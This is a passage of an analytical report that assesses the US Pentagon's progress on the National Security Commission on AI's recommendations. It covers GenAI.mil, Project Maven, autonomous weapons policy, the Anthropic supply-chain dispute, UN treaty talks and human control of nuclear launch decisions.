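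The examples officials give are mostly paperwork. Michael said the tool could draft a yearly report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune. Another official said a short-staffed team had used it to write its best such report in five years. The officials are praising their own program, but the savings are plausible because chatbots are good at summarizing documents. DefenseScoop reported that by April 2026 staff were also using the site to build agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

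The Maven Smart System is closer to combat. Project Maven began in 2017 as software that recognized objects in drone video. It has since grown into a system, made by Palantir, that combines satellite images, drone footage and other sensor data so that officers can find and track targets. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 military users, and the Pentagon had raised the limit on its contract to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget.

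In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. It set up seven priority projects, including GenAI.mil and one on drone swarms, and directed the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also ordered the services to follow data-sharing rules from 2021. That order is good evidence that the services had not shared their data by the commission's deadline.

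US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign against Iran, 28 February 2026, and The Washington Post reported that Maven, running Anthropic's Claude, helped propose and rank the targets. That spring the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified systems, according to Good Morning America. The seven did not include Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

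### Does access to a chatbot count?

A defender of the Pentagon could argue that GenAI.mil meets the definition. The commission asked for basic digital skills and "access" to software, and more than half the workforce has now used some of the world's most capable AI software. People also learn by using a tool. The commission had urged the Pentagon to adopt proven commercial AI for office work, so the chatbots are part of what it wanted.

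The argument fails on timing, because the site was three weeks old when 2025 ended and had reached just over a third of the workforce by February. It also omits the second half of the definition, which covers the use of AI throughout training, exercises and operations. A chatbot on an unclassified network can draft a memo, but passing a radar track from a ship to an aircraft requires connecting the two systems and testing the link.

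*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight obstacles that remained in August 2026, including testing, integration with older equipment, industrial capacity and cultural inertia. Its main case is autonomous drones. Giving everyone access to AI tools does not remove any of these obstacles. Shortly before the deadline, SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) likewise concluded that allied militaries were not ready for the kind of war that AI and drones were creating. SCSP advocates faster adoption, so it is likely to be hard to satisfy, but GAO has no such interest and found many of the same gaps.

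Of the four parts of the definition, the Pentagon came closest to meeting the one on software access by the end of 2025. The military was also using AI in operations by then, through Maven, though Maven's 20,000 users were under 1% of the workforce. Shared infrastructure was clearly not in place. There is too little evidence to score the troops' basic skills, but the Pentagon's inability to count its specialists is a bad sign.

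The intelligence agencies had the same 2025 deadline, but their budgets and most of their audits are secret, so there is too little public information to judge whether they met it. One of them, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, took over much of Project Maven in 2023 and uses AI to detect objects in satellite images. VentureBeat reported that the commission also wanted the agencies to automate many of their tasks by 2030, a deadline that has not yet passed.

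### The warning about military superiority

In the executive summary of its final report, NSCAI warned that the armed forces' technical advantage "could be lost within the next decade" if they did not adopt AI faster. The second chapter of the January draft was more alarming. In it, the commission cited senior military leaders who had warned that, on current trends, the United States would lose its superiority within five years. The final summary doubled the period, changed "will" to "could", and narrowed the condition from military trends in general to the adoption of AI.

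Robert Work had already argued in a paper for the think tank CNAS (2019) that China might be close to canceling out America's technological edge through a patient, well-funded strategy. Nine months after the commission reported, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center (2021) declared the era of US military primacy over. It gave the example of the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis, when Washington sent aircraft carriers in response to Chinese missile tests. China has since built missiles that could sink carriers that came so close. The Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024), another panel that Congress had created, judged that China had largely negated the US advantage in the western Pacific.

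If these later assessments are right, the United States has lost its military superiority in the region that matters most for a war with China, mainly because of China's missiles, ships and two decades of investment, and AI had little to do with it. The commission would then have been right to worry about the military balance but wrong, or at least premature, in naming AI as the cause. US forces still have a large advantage in most of the rest of the world.

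Short of a war, the best evidence would come from war games that planners repeat every few years with the same rules and updated forces. In 2023 CSIS published the results of a war game that simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The invasion failed in most runs, but the United States usually lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Whether that counts as superiority depends on whether the measure is winning or winning with bearable losses. A war game also shows only what follows from its designers' assumptions, and nobody outside the two governments knows how well either side's AI would work under jamming and deception.

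The Pentagon could isolate the effect of AI by running the same exercise with and without it. It could then compare how long units take to strike a target after detecting it, how often they misidentify targets, and how much their performance drops when an opponent cuts their communications. The Pentagon would also need comparable evidence about Chinese forces, which only intelligence agencies could supply. The Iran campaign shows that AI can help commanders strike many targets quickly, but Iran could not contest the air or the networks as China could.

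The commission's warning can't be scored yet, because the decade it covers ends in March 2031. The warning was also conditional on the Pentagon adopting AI too slowly, and adoption has been much faster since December 2025. If that continues and the United States keeps its advantage, the warning will not have been tested.

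## Autonomous weapons and human control of nuclear arms

The commission's most disputed advice concerned weapons that choose their own targets. In chapter 4 of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it set out four judgments:

1. Armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if a human authorizes the use and the weapons are properly designed and tested.
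2. The Pentagon's existing procedures can keep American autonomous weapons safe and lawful.
3. There is little evidence that rivals, mainly Russia and China, have procedures as strict.
4. A global ban is unwise, because states have not agreed on what it would cover, nobody could verify it, and Russia and China would probably not honor it.

The claim about lawfulness rests on two rules of war. Armies must distinguish civilians from fighters, and they may not launch attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians relative to the military gain. The commission left it to human commanders to weigh the harm against the gain. It argued that once a commander has approved an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete the remaining steps alone and the commander stays accountable. A weapon that spends hours over a city would need fresh approval more often than one under the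 sea, where there are few civilians and conditions change little.

The commission took four positions on this subject and also made two forecasts. Schmidt and Work predicted in their letter that states, criminals and terrorists would combine AI software with drones anyone can buy. Chapter 4 adds that AI weapons are "likely to proliferate" and that this could push states to field untested systems in a hurry.

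### How far the weapons have spread

Most of the AI on attack drones in Ukraine only steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. A pilot flies the drone by video link, picks out a vehicle or a trench, and locks the software onto it. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone uses its camera to steer itself the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That July, the company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

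These drones don't meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. Some much older weapons do. ARI, an advocacy group in Washington, gives the examples of the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems, which can select and engage targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot.

| What the weapon does | Examples | Public evidence |
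|---|---|---|
| Steers itself to a target a person chose | Camera-guided attack drones in Ukraine | Strong: routine use |
| Selects targets of a narrow type by fixed rules | Phalanx, Patriot, the radar-hunting Harpy | Strong: decades of service |
| Uses AI to find and select vehicles or people | Kargu-2 in Libya, Saker Scout in Ukraine, Russia's V2U | Weak: a handful of reports |

The evidence in the last row has obvious problems. A UN panel wrote in March 2021, days after the commission reported, that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating forces in Libya and could attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets in Libya, and the manufacturer denied that they could. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drone had carried out a few attacks without an operator, but Saker has a commercial interest in that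 claim. The account that Russia's V2U searches for its own targets comes from Ukrainian military intelligence.

Even campaigners, who have good reason to stress how far autonomous weapons have spread, describe limited use. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said that armed drones had struck targets independently in select instances, and the article noted that such weapons had not been widely rolled out.

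There appears to be no well-documented case of a criminal or terrorist group using AI to guide a drone to its target. Islamic State was dropping grenades from commercial quadcopters in Iraq by 2016, well before the commission started work, and Mexican cartels have since adopted the tactic, but people were flying those drones. Guidance software is cheap and much of it is free, so a first case would not be surprising, though an attack might leave little trace of what had guided the drone.

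The forecast about cheap AI drones is therefore partly borne out. It was right about states, and not yet about criminals and terrorists.

### The Pentagon's safeguards

The second judgment relies heavily on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to build each weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Senior officials must approve most lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the policy does not require a person to approve every shot. In January 2023 the Pentagon reissued the directive with the same structure, adding the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to support the reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can still waive a review for urgent military need.

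The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the review process was still in place in July 2026 and that "appropriate levels" had never been clearly defined. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define the phrase in June, in its draft of the next defense act. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record which targets it selected and why. The draft would also write the reviews into law and create a database of failures and near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to slow the Pentagon down.

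The directive survived, but the Pentagon weakened some of the institutions behind it. The commission had based its confidence on rigorous testing, military lawyers who advise commanders, and the Pentagon's record of learning from civilian deaths. In February 2025 Hegseth fired the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Soon afterwards the Pentagon moved to close the offices it had set up in 2022 and 2023 to reduce civilian harm. In May Hegseth cut the staff of the operational testing office by about half, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would have the same office check that autonomous weapons work against an enemy that adapts.

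This evidence doesn't prove that the Pentagon has fielded an unsafe autonomous weapon. The Pentagon doesn't publish a list of the weapons it has reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply the directive. But the commission was judging the procedures as they stood in 2021, with the staff to carry them out, and the evidence since then counts against its confidence in them.

The forecast about untested systems is partly borne out for a similar reason. There is clear pressure to move quickly. Hegseth has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed", and *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) reported plans for a command to advance robotic and autonomous forces across the services, due to start work in late 2027. It is much harder to establish whether officials have skipped tests. The commission expected the worst haste from Russia and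 China, and secrecy there prevents a fair comparison. China published a position paper on military AI in December 2021 that called for human control, but neither country appears to have published anything like Directive 3000.09. The third judgment therefore still stands, though a lack of public evidence is a weak basis for it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused to rely on the Pentagon's procedures. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.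 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

Over the following days, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

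The Pentagon argued that the law and the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a tool. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that officials rejected any restrictions, citing national security. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the dispute was more about who sets the limits than about any planned use.

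Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently. He was also concerned that surveillance law had fallen behind. Officials can already buy data about Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent them from using AI to combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone.

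The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In late August she ruled for Anthropic again, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the administrative record meant to justify the designation as "slim". A week later Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. The second designation, under a 2018 procurement security law, was still in force.

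The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed that designation and was more sympathetic to the government throughout. In April it declined to suspend the designation. MeriTalk quoted the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war. In May Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

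Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic claims that the ruling gives the defense secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings favorable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

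The two courts ruled on purchasing powers, procedure and free speech, and neither had to decide whether an AI model can safely select targets. Anthropic's objection is more relevant to the commission's judgments because it matches the condition the commission set. The commission had endorsed autonomous weapons only if they were properly designed and tested, and Anthropic was warning that its model was not ready for that use.

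### The risk to civilians

Critics objected from the start that the commission was too little concerned about harm to civilians. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told the BBC in 2021 that its advice could spread weapons that select whom to kill and would lead to grave violations of international law.

The commission thought AI could save civilian lives. According to a study it cited, misidentified targets caused about half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in the Afghanistan war. A system that recognizes targets better than a tired soldier would prevent some of those deaths. The commission also warned that if a person had to approve every step, commanders might turn to cruder, unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

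This argument is reasonable, but it depends on AI recognizing targets accurately during a war, and ARI gives good reasons to doubt that it can. Engineers wrote the older systems as explicit rules, so they can trace why one fired. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples and can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston may do badly over Russia, and its confidence scores may be just as high when it is wrong. The commission wrote that armed forces "have been" using autonomous weapons lawfully, but that record comes largely from older systems, so it is weak evidence about machine-learning ones.

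Human authorization also protects civilians less than it appears to. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation, especially when they have seconds to decide and hundreds of targets to review. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defense. Five seconds is very little time to tell a school from a barracks, and the proposal suggests that decisions could otherwise be even shorter.

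The war with Iran has made the question more pressing. In March 2026 a group of senators wrote to Hegseth about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties in Iran. ARI cites documented targeting errors in the campaign and says it is unclear whether analysts could properly check the AI's recommendations. This doesn't show that AI caused any particular error, and humans were still meant to make the decisions in these operations.

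### The treaty talks

The commission argued against a ban on autonomous weapons because Russia and China could sign it and cheat, while the United States and its allies gave up useful weapons. Some history supports this argument. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program after signing the treaty that banned them, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty against landmines, which Russia had never joined. But states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without any inspections, and armies have largely avoided them.

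Most governments want new rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2023, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against one. These resolutions are not binding. The formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where 128 countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

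That convention held its review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 supported new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats quoted in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) listed Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the other countries resisting binding rules.

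*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the draft text changed on the last night. Løvold writes for a newsletter from a group campaigning for a treaty, but the news agencies describe the same outcome. The majority first gave up a binding "protocol" for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected those words too. By half past three, the delegates had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and experts will report back in 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) noted that the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

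There is no ban, and the commission's judgment that one was not feasible has held up so far, but its reasons have held up less well. Definitions are still a problem. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon even as the Pentagon rushed to put AI into weapons. But the decisive dispute in Geneva was over whether to negotiate binding rules at all. Nobody has tested whether states could verify a treaty or whether Russia and China would comply with one. The United States also helped prevent a ban, following the policy the commission had recommended.

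The commission was also arguing against a broader proposal than the Geneva draft that failed. It opposed a general ban on autonomous weapons but left room to regulate particular types if states could verify compliance. The Geneva draft combined prohibitions on some weapons with restrictions on others. In 2021 the commission noted that no US treaty ally supported a ban, and it worried that a treaty would divide the allies. By 2026 Belgium, a NATO member, was leading the push for binding rules, so the allies were divided even without a treaty.

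### Who can order a nuclear strike

The commission wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, to include this in its next Nuclear Posture Review, and to press Russia and China for the same promise. It accepted that nobody could verify such promises, but argued that each country has less reason to automate its own launches if it believes the others have not automated theirs.

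The United States fulfilled its part of the commission's recommendation in October 2022, when the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. This went further than the commission had asked, because it covered the information a president receives as well as the order. Britain and France made the same commitment jointly with the United States that year.

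A review is only policy, so a later president can replace it. The Senate committee's draft would make part of it law by prohibiting AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the draft would still allow AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. The commission wanted AI to help with early warning. Human authorization alone doesn't remove the danger of a machine's mistake, because a president with only minutes to respond might have little beyond a computer's assessment to go on.

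On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included a sentence saying so in their published accounts of the meeting. China agreed sooner than the commission might have expected, given that Chinese experts had been hesitant in unofficial talks. The statement is not backed by a treaty or inspections, but the commission had asked only for a political commitment.

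Russia appears to have made no comparable public promise. It inherited a Soviet system known as Perimeter, or "dead hand", built to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. Experts disagree about how much of it is automatic. The commission had hoped to raise AI in the regular US–Russian talks on strategic stability, but the United States suspended them after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and China have made the commitment, so the request is partly met.

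The commission also wanted regular talks with China on military AI. The two governments first met officially on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and after a summit in September 2026 Washington announced a standing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and China's account contained only the more general statement that the two countries should keep AI under human control.
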